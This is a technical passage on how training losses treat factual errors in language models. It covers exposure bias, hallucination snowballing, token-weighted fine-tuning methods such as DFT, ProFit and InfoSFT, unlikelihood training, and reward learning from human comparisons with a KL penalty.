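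But the raters judged whether the text was grammatical, informative and logical, not whether it was true, so a fluent paragraph about Nigel Goldsmith's career in the European Parliament could have scored well even if it was false.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect in longer texts. The researchers had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens, and used a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for a human writer. They compared how far the two models' predictions diverged on human text and on GPT-2's own text. When GPT-2 always picked the most probable token, the total divergence on its own text was 61% higher than its error rate on human text would imply. The excess was 70% with beam search and 39% with ordinary random sampling. Perplexity on human text does not measure this difference.

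Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic, but the total was 1.7 times as high, while the worst case would allow hundreds of times. Divergence also includes faults other than invented facts, such as repetition. In one example, a model that always picked the most probable token kept repeating the same sentence about a naval blockade.

The evidence is more direct for false statements. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 10,733 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered "No" and gave the factors 3 and 3,577. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of the false claims in its explanations as false when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%. The claims fitted a wrong answer already in the text,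 and lack of knowledge does not explain most of them.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions likely to make a model's errors grow as it continues its own text. Each question took several steps to answer, but both models tested nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". Asking them to reason first greatly reduced wrong answers, although most of the remaining wrong answers still included a false claim that the model could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

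*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's own past errors make further errors more likely in long tasks made of simple steps. Hiding older steps helped, though this works only if the task does not depend on them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the same line of work as showing that larger models were just as prone to the effect, but that letting the model reason before answering removed it.

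Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% of claims that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71. The larger model was more accurate in both cases, but its errors depended more on whether the previous claim was supported.

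Errors might also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, and the link remained. He also adjusted the token probabilities of six models as they wrote, using a stronger model as a guide, which cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. Some of that reduction may come from the stronger model steering the weaker one away from false tokens, but the experiment is better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones than the clustering alone.

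### Scheduled sampling and overlap scores

Early remedies exposed the model to its own output during training. In scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, training starts with human text as the context and gradually replaces more of it with the model's own tokens. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this as a move from "teacher forcing", the usual term for training on reference text, towards free running.

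When a model is trained on its own predictions, the reference does not adapt to what the model wrote. If the reference is "The blaze killed three people" and the model's first token is "Three", the target for the second token is still "blaze", so training makes "Three blaze" more probable. *S²LMR* (2026), which searches long documents in several steps, found that training on a system's own predictions can do more harm than exposure bias does, and kept the correct earlier steps as context.

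Also in 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed sequence-level training. The model writes a whole text, a program scores it against the reference with ROUGE or BLEU, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more probable. This avoids targets like "Three blaze" because the score applies to the whole text.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether Shen and colleagues' minimum risk training reduces invented content. They first trained German–English translation models on medical texts with the likelihood loss, then continued with minimum risk training, using BLEU to set the penalties. On texts from other fields, the original models often produced fluent sentences unrelated to the source. One translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". Minimum risk training reduced the share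 of such translations from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. On medical texts, the share was only 1 to 2% before the extra training.

The token probabilities suggest why. In unfamiliar fields, the original model gave random medical sentences about the same probability as the correct translation after the first few tokens. Once the model had started a wrong sentence, the German text did little to correct it. Minimum risk training raised the probability of the correct translation relative to the random sentences. But it also changed the loss, so reduced exposure bias may not explain the whole improvement.

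### Token-by-token guidance from a teacher

A score for a whole text does not show which token went wrong. On-policy distillation provides feedback on each one, using another model as a teacher:

1. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer.
2. At each position in that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

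A common loss sums KL(student ‖ teacher) over the positions in the student's answer. In ordinary distillation, the student instead trains on text the teacher wrote. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) shows that the quadratic worst case also applies to ordinary distillation.

On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2010. DAgger lets the system act, has an expert say what to do in each situation the system reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Having a person do this for every token would be far too slow, but a teacher model can do it automatically. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to recover reasoning ability in heavily compressed models. NVIDIA used it across several domains for Nemotron-Cascade 2, and the method has become common enough for a survey, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large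 Language Models* (2026).

If the student writes "UKIP leader Nigel", a good teacher with the article in its context should give "Nigel" a low probability, and training will discourage it. The teacher's guidance on the following sentences may be less reliable, because it must then continue a text about Nigel Goldsmith. It too may favour a mention of the European Parliament, much as GPT-4 supplied factors for a prime number. The worst case described by Rohatgi and colleagues also remains, because the loss still adds up separate scores for each token.

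Developers can also teach recovery with ordinary SFT if the demonstrations include corrections. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models better at retracting wrong answers that they could recognise as wrong when asked separately.

### Why repairing one fault can leave the other

Exposure bias concerns the text that comes before a token, while the OpenAI group's complaint is about how much weight the loss gives the token itself. A developer could multiply the loss on names and numbers by ten and still train only on reference text. The model might then invent fewer names, but it would still not be trained to recover after inventing one.

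In on-policy distillation, the student writes the preceding text, but the loss still depends only on probabilities. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.70 and the teacher gives it 0.001, that word adds 0.70 × log(0.70/0.001), or 4.59 nats, to the KL divergence. It adds the same amount whether it is a false "seven" in a death toll or a harmless "fire" where the teacher strongly favors "blaze". A good teacher will usually give both synonyms a reasonable probability, so in practice the penalty for many harmless substitutions should be small. But the loss cannot treat a false death toll as more serious than an unusual word that the teacher rates equally improbable.

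*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that SFT with uniform weights cannot bridge the gap between training and use. Unequal weights would not close the gap either if the model still trained with reference text as its context, but they could reduce its effect by preventing some of the first errors. In the 50-token example, halving the error rate would lower the worst case from 25 wrong tokens to 12.5.

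## Giving tokens different weights

The most direct repair is to multiply each token's term in the loss by a weight, so that missing a fact costs more than missing a synonym:

weighted loss = −w₁ log p(y₁ | x) − w₂ log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − wₙ log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Standard SFT sets every weight to 1. In the death-toll example, Model A gave a low probability to the word "blaze", Model B gave a low probability to the number "three", and both had a loss of 1.49 nats. If "three" gets a weight of 10 and "blaze" keeps a weight of 1, Model A's loss becomes 2.44 nats and Model B's becomes 13.97. Training also corrects Model B's death toll ten times as strongly as before.

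Choosing the weights is difficult because nobody can go through billions of tokens by hand. Most researchers have calculated the weights from the model's own probabilities. Some have decided in advance which kinds of token matter, and others have had people or stronger models mark the wrong words.

### Weights from the model's own probabilities

The probability of each reference token is a convenient source of weights because training computes it anyway. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use the probability itself as the weight and call the method Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT):

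DFT loss = −Σ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of reference token t, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the weight as a constant when it calculates the correction.

Their reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. The SFT gradient can be rewritten as an average over the model's own outputs, where an output gets a reward only if it matches the reference exactly. That reward is one divided by the output's probability, so a reference with a probability of 0.01 has a reward of 100. Multiplying the reward by the probability makes it 1 for every reference. The resulting gradient equals that of −p, the alternative loss that *Beyond Log Likelihood* studies.

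Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, ignore every token whose probability is below a threshold and train on the rest as usual. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, give the most weight to tokens of middling probability:

InfoSFT weight = p × max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(p)), where logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]

The constant 0.93 is roughly a model's average confidence in the tokens of its own correct answers. Tokens predicted with confidence above 0.93 get no weight, because the model already predicts them well enough.

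| Probability of the reference token | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ProFit, with a threshold of 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| InfoSFT | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.35 |

Only the proportions within a row matter, since the learning rate sets the overall scale.

The reported gains in mathematics and coding are large. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 15.9% on five mathematics tests before training. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, it averaged 18.0% with SFT and 31.6% with DFT. On HumanEval, a coding test, a 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 62.2% before training, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

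A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.3% on five tests when trained with ProFit, compared with 41.4% when trained with SFT. More than half of that gain came from one test of school mathematics, on which standard SFT had cut the model's score from 82.5% to 55.4%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ProFit's average was only 0.3 points above SFT's.

Some of DFT's advantage may come from how the mathematics tests sampled answers. Wu and colleagues drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, which penalises a model that spreads its probability widely. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead took the most probable token each time, on a set of 500 mathematics problems:

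| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 33.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.2% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 27.8% |

SFT beat DFT on two of the three models under this rule. When each model had eight tries per problem, SFT beat DFT on all three. DFT had made the Qwen models' output distributions so narrow that their samples hardly varied.

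*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. If the current model gives token v probability p(v), and a share q(v) of demonstrators write v, the next target under DFT is proportional to q(v) × p(v). Each repetition of this step multiplies by q(v) again, until the model always writes the token that demonstrators write most often. If 70% of people write "fire" and 30% write "blaze", a model trained to the limit with DFT would write only "fire".

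That is harmless for synonyms, and it could help with bad references. If 2% of headlines add an unsupported "Thursday", standard SFT teaches the model to add it 2% of the time, but the DFT target for it would shrink towards zero. But the derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum at every step, and the experiments did not measure whether DFT-trained models add fewer unsupported details.

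### Why confidence is a poor guide to importance

These formulas don't take a token's meaning into account. Suppose one demonstration correctly says that a little-known chemist was born in 1874, and another says 1847 because of a typo. If the model gives each date a probability of 0.01, DFT gives both a weight of 0.01, InfoSFT gives both 0.07, and ProFit ignores both. An unexpected "blaze" with the same probability would also get the same weight.

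Liu and colleagues argue that improbable tokens are mostly replaceable. They had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into core tokens, which carry the reasoning, and trivial ones, which affect only style. A small Qwen model gave most core tokens a high probability, and most of the tokens it gave a low probability were trivial. The difference was statistically significant, but it shows only that an improbable token is more likely to be trivial. An obscure name or date can be improbable and still be the point of the sentence. Liu and colleagues say that their assumption holds mainly for tasks that depend on logic, such as mathematics.

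The theory behind InfoSFT shows what information is missing. Its ideal weight compares the model's probability p with the expert's own probability for the same token, p*:

ideal weight = p × [logit(p*) − logit(p)]

Suppose the model gives both "blaze" and "three" a probability of 0.25. If 30% of demonstrators write "blaze" and 99% write "three", the bracket is 0.25 for "blaze" and 5.69 for "three". The ideal rule would therefore weight the death toll more than twenty times as heavily as the synonym. But each prompt usually has only one demonstration, so p* is unknown. InfoSFT replaces it with the constant 0.93, which gives both words the same weight. Even the ideal rule would measure only how much demonstrators agree, which is not quite the same as how much an error matters. Everyone may write "people" after "three", but getting that word slightly wrong would do little harm.

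Some researchers add a second signal, the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model strongly favours one token. Yu and colleagues explain that probability alone does not reliably separate hard reasoning steps from noise. But methods that use entropy differ in how they apply it. When entropy is low and the reference token is improbable, as when the model strongly expects "seven" and the reference has "three", EAFT reduces the correction and RankTuner increases it. Which is better depends on whether the reference is right, and neither probability nor entropy shows whether it is.

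All these weights are zero or positive. With a weight w, the direct correction raises the reference token's logit in proportion to w(1 − p) and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to w times that token's probability. Li and colleagues point out that such a weight can shrink or enlarge this correction but never reverse it. If a demonstrator wrote "seven" by mistake, the weight can at most make training ignore the word at that position. They limit the claim to the direct effect on one position, since corrections elsewhere could still lower the probability of "seven" through the shared parameters.

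Their own method, SCALE, starts with ordinary SFT and freezes the result. It then learns controls that can weaken, reverse or strengthen what fine-tuning added, adjusting them to make the model as certain as possible of its next token. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SCALE averaged 37.8% in mathematics, compared with 32.8% for DFT. However, the SCALE score comes from the best of 42 settings, and Li and colleagues used the test scores to pick it.

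Certainty is also a risky goal for factual claims. In the simple two-answer case that Li and colleagues analyse, greater certainty helps only if the model already favours the right answer. Model B, which gives "seven" a probability of 0.70, would give that false death toll an even higher probability.

### Tests on factual questions

Most tests of these methods use mathematics and code, but a few test factual knowledge. The clearest is a small experiment by Wu and colleagues on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. Accuracy was 31.2% before fine-tuning, 36.6% after SFT and 30.1% after DFT. They conclude that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions, and that SFT is the better choice for teaching new facts.

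ProFit's results are mixed. Its scores on graduate-level science questions fell slightly as Liu and colleagues raised the threshold, which they attribute to rare names and terms falling below it. It beat SFT on history questions at all three model sizes, by 6 points for the largest. The training data were 2,000 general instructions and answers, so the history result probably reflects how well the model kept or used knowledge it already had.

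Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10,000 medical questions to compare several weighting rules. They took the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model because, when the weights come from the model being trained, tokens that start out likely tend to get more weight and become even more likely.

| Tokens used in training | Average accuracy on three medical tests |
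|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.4% |
| All, with equal weight | 33.4% |
| All, weighted by probability | 35.8% |
| Most probable half only | 30.6% |
| Least probable half only | 35.7% |

Keeping only the most probable tokens, much as ProFit does, left the model worse than before training, while keeping only the least probable ones beat ordinary SFT. In ProFit's own tests, mostly of mathematics and reasoning, training on only the improbable tokens did worse than SFT. This difference fits the idea that improbable tokens carry more of the useful content when the task depends on specialist knowledge. But weighting by probability, which favours the likely tokens, worked just as well, so the pattern isn't simple.

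All of these tests count correct answers, so they do not show how often a model invents something when it could have said that it didn't know. A low weight on unfamiliar facts might reduce this, since Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts makes a model less accurate on other questions. But the weights apply to single tokens. In the answer "Benedict is in Hubbard County", DFT would give "Hubbard" almost no weight but still train the model to write "Benedict is in", after which it has to name some place. The claim-level methods that Becker and colleagues compared avoid this problem by deleting the whole claim.

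### Deciding in advance which tokens matter

Developers can ask people which errors matter to them instead of using the model's confidence. For *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important*, Choshen, Shifman and Abend (2022) showed American native speakers sentences with grammatical errors and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 100, that the mistakes bothered them. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error added to the annoyance.

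Verb errors, spelling and similar slips, and unnecessary words were among the errors that annoyed readers most, while missing words bothered them much less. How common an error was did not predict how much readers minded it. Many errors with words like "a" and "the" are very frequent, for example, but readers did not consider them very important. Common errors contribute more terms to the loss, so standard training weights errors by how often they occur rather than by how much they bother readers.

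Choshen and colleagues sent out about 58,000 sentences for rating at half a dollar per hundred, or roughly $290 in total, and the work took less than two days. In a first experiment, they weighted the corrected words in the training data by the importance of the error. The system improved more on the errors with higher weights than on others, "although not by a large margin". They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence that importance weights work.

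This approach is harder to apply to factual errors. In grammar correction, a table of error types can record that readers dislike wrong verb endings, and the training data show where each error is. But whether "seven" is wrong in a summary of a fire depends on the fire, so a table of error types can't include it. A developer could still give all names, numbers and dates a high weight, on the assumption that errors in them tend to be serious.

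Another result by Hu and colleagues implies that this rule has a side effect. When the weights are fixed, the best model gives each token a probability proportional to its share among the demonstrators times its weight. Suppose again that 2% of headlines add an unsupported "Thursday" and the other 98% continue with an ordinary word. With a weight of 10 on dates, the weighted shares are 0.20 and 0.98, so the best model adds "Thursday" 17% of the time. That is about eight times as often as the demonstrators do, even though the weight was meant to make dates more accurate. This problem doesn't arise in the death-toll example because every plausible word in that position is a number and gets the same weight.

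In tasks with a single final answer, a token's position can indicate how much it matters. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note that a worked solution may contain hundreds of reasoning tokens and only a few answer tokens, so the reasoning dominates the loss. Their method, SFTKey, first trains the model on the whole text, then computes the loss on only the answer tokens. In this second stage, the model still reads the reasoning but is not trained to predict it.

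Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score for correct answers and 30% for the right format. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.767 to 0.844. About 80% of the gain came from one of the four datasets, a large collection of mathematics problems, and nearly all the rest from a set of school mathematics problems. On OpenBookQA, which tests scientific facts and reasoning, the score did not change for this model and fell for two of the smaller ones. The second stage also adds training, which may account for some of the improvement.

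After training on the answer tokens alone, without the first stage, the same Qwen model produced the required format for only 59% of the school mathematics problems, compared with almost 100% after training on all tokens. The model may still learn how to write a usable answer from tokens that look unimportant.

Hu and colleagues' own method finds the important tokens automatically by giving a frozen copy of the model a hint, such as the correct final answer to a mathematics problem. Each token's weight is the probability that this copy gives it, which equals

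weight = p(token) × p(answer | text including the token) / p(answer | text before the token)

The fraction is above 1 if the token makes the correct answer more likely, so this weight is closer to a measure of importance than confidence alone is. The method did better than SFT and other weighting schemes in most of the tests, which again covered only mathematics and code.

It might work for facts if someone supplied a suitable hint. Suppose a note stating the death toll raised the frozen model's probability of "three" from 0.25 to 0.95 and left "blaze" at 0.25. Training would then count "three" almost four times as heavily as "blaze". But someone would still have to choose which facts matter and include them in the note.

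### Marking the wrong words

A more radical proposal is to have people highlight the wrong words in a summary, so that training could lower the probability of those words directly. Commentators raised it in 2020 as an objection to the OpenAI group's method, in which people compare whole summaries, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning uses that model's scores to adjust which tokens the summarizer chooses. If a summary puts a fire in Seattle instead of Portland, the reader wants "Seattle" to be less probable at that point. Having people judge the whole summary, and then training a model to work out which word caused the judgment, seems needlessly indirect.

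Others replied that the marks would still have to be converted into a training signal, and that the result would be much the same method with a horizon of one step. In reinforcement learning, the horizon is how far ahead the consequences of a choice count. Marks would make a one-step horizon workable by giving each token its own reward. Without them, the model would learn only from its last token, because the OpenAI method scores only the finished summary. The proposal's defenders conceded that they had no obvious loss for marked tokens, and that simply raising the probability of good tokens and lowering that of bad ones might not train well.

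Later measurements support the premise that errors are often confined to a few words. In answers by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to financial questions, *BALTO* (2026) reports that invented content made up 2.77% of the tokens on average, or five or six in an answer of 200. A single penalty for the whole answer would also discourage the other 194 or so. An answer with one wrong figure may get the same penalty as one that is wrong throughout. Errors were still common across answers, and for many questions, most of the eight sampled answers contained at least one. *BALTO* therefore argues for feedback on individual tokens.

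None of the weights above can lower the probability of a marked word, because that takes a negative correction. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* makes the same distinction between positive priority, which filters or amplifies tokens, and signed priority, which can also train against them. The simplest signed method would give the marked word a weight of −1 in the usual loss. But the downward push on its logit would then be 1 − p, which grows as the word's probability p falls, so training would push hardest on words that the model had already stopped using.

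Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves, solves this by using a different loss for unwanted tokens:

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

The loss's gradient on the unwanted token's logit is p, the token's probability, so the push weakens as the token becomes less likely. If an annotator marks Model B's "seven", which has a probability of 0.70, the correction pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.70. The other tokens' logits are pushed up by the same total, divided in proportion to their current probabilities, so "three" receives 0.58 and the rest share 0.12.

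That works because the model already gave "three" the next highest probability. When a model hasn't learned the answer, lowering the probability of one guess mostly raises the probability of another. Marking "Texas" as the wrong location for Benedict would make the model more likely to answer Louisiana or New Mexico. SPOT, a method from Yu and colleagues, avoids this by having a stronger model correct the wrong step with as few edits as possible. Training then reinforces the correction and penalises the error.

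Huang and colleagues used this loss on the invented passages that GPT-4o had marked, and found only a small gain over training on unmarked summaries alone. Theirs is one of the few direct comparisons on invented facts. Unlike weights on demonstrations, marks like these can also apply to text that a model wrote, so they give the model some training on its own errors.

Deciding exactly which tokens to mark is difficult. If the vocabulary splits "Seattle" into "Se" and "attle", the model chooses the city at "Se". Marking "attle" as well would teach the model to misspell the name, since "attle" is the right continuation. Errors can also begin before the words that look false. GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" when asked whether 10,733 is prime, then gave false factors. An annotator might mark the factors, even though the error began with "No".

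One way around this is to judge units larger than a token. Fine-Grained RLHF (2023) trains separate reward models for different kinds of error. For long answers to questions, one model scores each sentence for factual errors, and others score irrelevant passages and missing information. Reinforcement learning then uses the combined scores, so a developer can give factual errors more weight than irrelevance. This comes closer than any of the probability-based weights to the distinction between important and unimportant errors that the OpenAI group found missing. In human evaluations, the method led to fewer factual errors than a single reward learned from comparisons of whole answers. However, it still uses the reinforcement learning that the 2020 objection was meant to avoid.

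Marking factual errors takes more time and expertise than rating grammar. A native speaker can see at a glance that a verb is wrong, but checking a death toll means reading the article, and checking a medical summary requires someone who understands the patient's record, such as the medical students who marked summaries for Hegselmann and colleagues.

Using a model as the annotator is much cheaper, but it may miss many errors, as GPT-4o seemed to when Thulke and colleagues compared its annotations with expert labels. Missed errors do more harm if training treats every unmarked word as correct, because the model being trained then learns to repeat them.

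### Faults that no token carries

Some faults are omissions, so there is no wrong word to mark. A summary of a patient's record may be accurate in every sentence but fail to mention a dangerous allergy. An annotator could mark the end of the summary, where the model stopped too soon, but that mark would not show what was missing and might just teach the model to write longer summaries. For this reason, Fine-Grained RLHF scores missing information once for the whole answer.

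Contradictions cause a similar problem. If a summary says three people died and later says seven, a reader without the article can't tell which number to mark. A summary can also mislead through its selection of true facts, for example by reporting every argument for a policy and none against it. When a model outputs a guess instead of "I don't know", the error is in answering at all, and it may come several words before the false one. To judge faults like these, a reader has to consider the whole answer, often alongside a better one.

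## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Readers can often tell which of two summaries is better even when they can't identify the token that makes the difference. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on such judgements to score individual summaries, then used the scores to train their summarisers. A summary with a false death toll can score lower than one with an unexpected synonym, provided the labellers judge it to be worse.

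### A forerunner that mostly copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried an earlier version of the method at OpenAI. They showed labelers four summaries at a time, asked them to pick the best, and used 60,000 of these choices to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They told labelers that a summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the text.

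Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary more often than not.

Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions did not discourage it. Labelers can also check a copied sentence quickly, so some may have looked for copying instead of judging the summary. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for unsupported statements.

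| Training of the model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then comparisons | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Comparisons without SFT | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Training on comparisons made the model that copied much more accurate. The model that started from SFT copied far less, and its accuracy improved only slightly, by a margin that could easily be chance. Its summaries often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false.

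Ziegler and colleagues blamed much of the problem on the quality of their labels. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed less than half the time. The 2020 project therefore put much more effort into training its labelers.

### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon and colleagues used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and proceeded in four steps:

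1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the Reddit summaries with the ordinary likelihood loss.
2. Collect summaries from this model, from later versions of it and from the Reddit users, and ask labelers which of two is better.
3. Train a reward model to predict the labelers' choices.
4. Train the summariser by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model.

They repeated the last three steps as new batches of comparisons came in. This matters because a new policy can make mistakes that earlier policies did not. When Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons only on the original model's output, the final policy was often inaccurate.

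Before seeing the post, each labeler wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. In the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one subset, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

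The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Its loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary. The loss is therefore still a negative log likelihood, but the model now predicts which of two texts a person prefers instead of the words in one of them.

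### How comparisons price errors

Suppose a share s of labelers prefer summary A to summary B, and let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss on this pair is

−s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log σ(−d)

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − s, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = s, which gives

d = log [s / (1 − s)]

If labelers split evenly between "The blaze killed three people" and "The fire killed three people", the best-fitting reward gap is 0. If 95% of them prefer "The blaze killed three people" to "The blaze killed seven people", the gap is log 19, or 2.94. A reward fitted to these comparisons therefore penalizes the false number heavily and the synonym not at all, whereas the likelihood loss was 1.386 nats for either word when the model gave it a probability of 0.25.

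Real votes can be just as far apart. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the OpenAI data. In one pair, the summaries worded a question about a road trip across the United States slightly differently, and labelers split 11 to 11. In the other, both summaries described someone dating a married man, but one left out that he had separated from his wife and garbled the part about the friends' disapproval. All 22 labelers rejected that summary. The formula gives an infinite reward gap for a unanimous vote, but in practice the reward model's gap stays finite because training is short and the same parameters have to fit all the other pairs.

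The share of votes measures how many labelers agree, not how serious an error is. Nearly everyone would choose a summary that says "godparents" over an identical one that wrongly says "godmothers", so this minor error could also get a gap of 2.94. To put different errors on one scale, labelers need to compare summaries that contain different errors. If 95% of them prefer the summary with "godmothers" to one with a false death toll, the two gaps add up, and the summary with the false death toll scores 5.89 below the correct one. The labelers' confidence ratings might have given similar information, but the loss uses only which summary they chose.

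The gap also depends on how carefully people check. If 60% of labelers look up the death toll and always reject the summary that gets it wrong, while the rest choose at random, 80% of the votes go to the correct summary and the gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.39.

Sometimes labelers have no way of noticing an error. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise novels one passage at a time. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the passage alone does not make clear that the hand is for a dance, and the model wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage". Labelers judged such summaries against the text the model had been given, so the reward could hardly have penalised this mistake.

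### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last step, the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes summaries of Reddit posts and adjusts its parameters to raise the following reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

Here p is the policy's probability for the summary and p₀ is the supervised model's. The second term, averaged over the policy's summaries, is β times the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model. It discourages the policy from always writing the same thing and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

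The reward model scores only finished summaries, so the training algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which another network, the value function, estimates the final score from the text so far. PPO makes a token more probable if the estimate rises after it. Suppose Model B is about to write the death toll and assigns probability 0.70 to "seven" and 0.25 to "three", and ignore all other numbers. If "three" leads to a score of 0 and "seven" to −2.94, the expected score beforehand is −2.17. Writing "three" raises it by 2.17 and writing "seven" lowers it by 0.77, while a choice between "blaze" and "fire" leaves it unchanged. A perfect value function would thus link the score for the whole summary to the right word, without anyone marking that word. A real value function is less precise because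 it has to learn these estimates from many examples.

We can also work out where this training would lead if it ran to completion. For one post, the average reward is

Σ p(y) [r(y) − β log (p(y) / p₀(y))]

Define a new distribution p* by

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the average reward gives

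average reward = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when p equals p*. The best policy is therefore the supervised distribution with each summary's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Ziegler and colleagues give the same formula.

With β = 1, a reward gap of 2.94 divides the odds of the worse summary by 19. Model B's odds of "seven" against "three" were 70 to 25, or 2.8, and they fall to about 0.15. Among summaries that use either number, the share with the false "seven" drops from 74% to 13%. Model A's odds of "fire" against "blaze" were also 70 to 25, and they do not change, because the reward gap is 0. The OpenAI group had found that maximum likelihood training lacks this distinction between important and unimportant errors.

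However, how well the distinction survives depends on β. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their main models, which multiplies every reward gap by 20 before exponentiation.

| Labelers' split | Reward gap | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.20 | × 1.2 | × 55 |
| 95 to 5 | 2.94 | × 19 | × 4 × 10²⁵ |

At β = 0.05, the false death toll disappears almost completely, but so does most harmless variation, because the best policy follows mild preferences almost as strictly as facts. If 55% of labelers preferred "blaze", it would use that word 95% of the time, compared with 26% for the supervised model.

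Actual training stops well short of this optimum, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its result. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap even after two million practice texts, twice as many as the 2020 project used.

### What labelers preferred

In a 2020 study, labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a supervised model ten times as large to the users' own 43% of the time.

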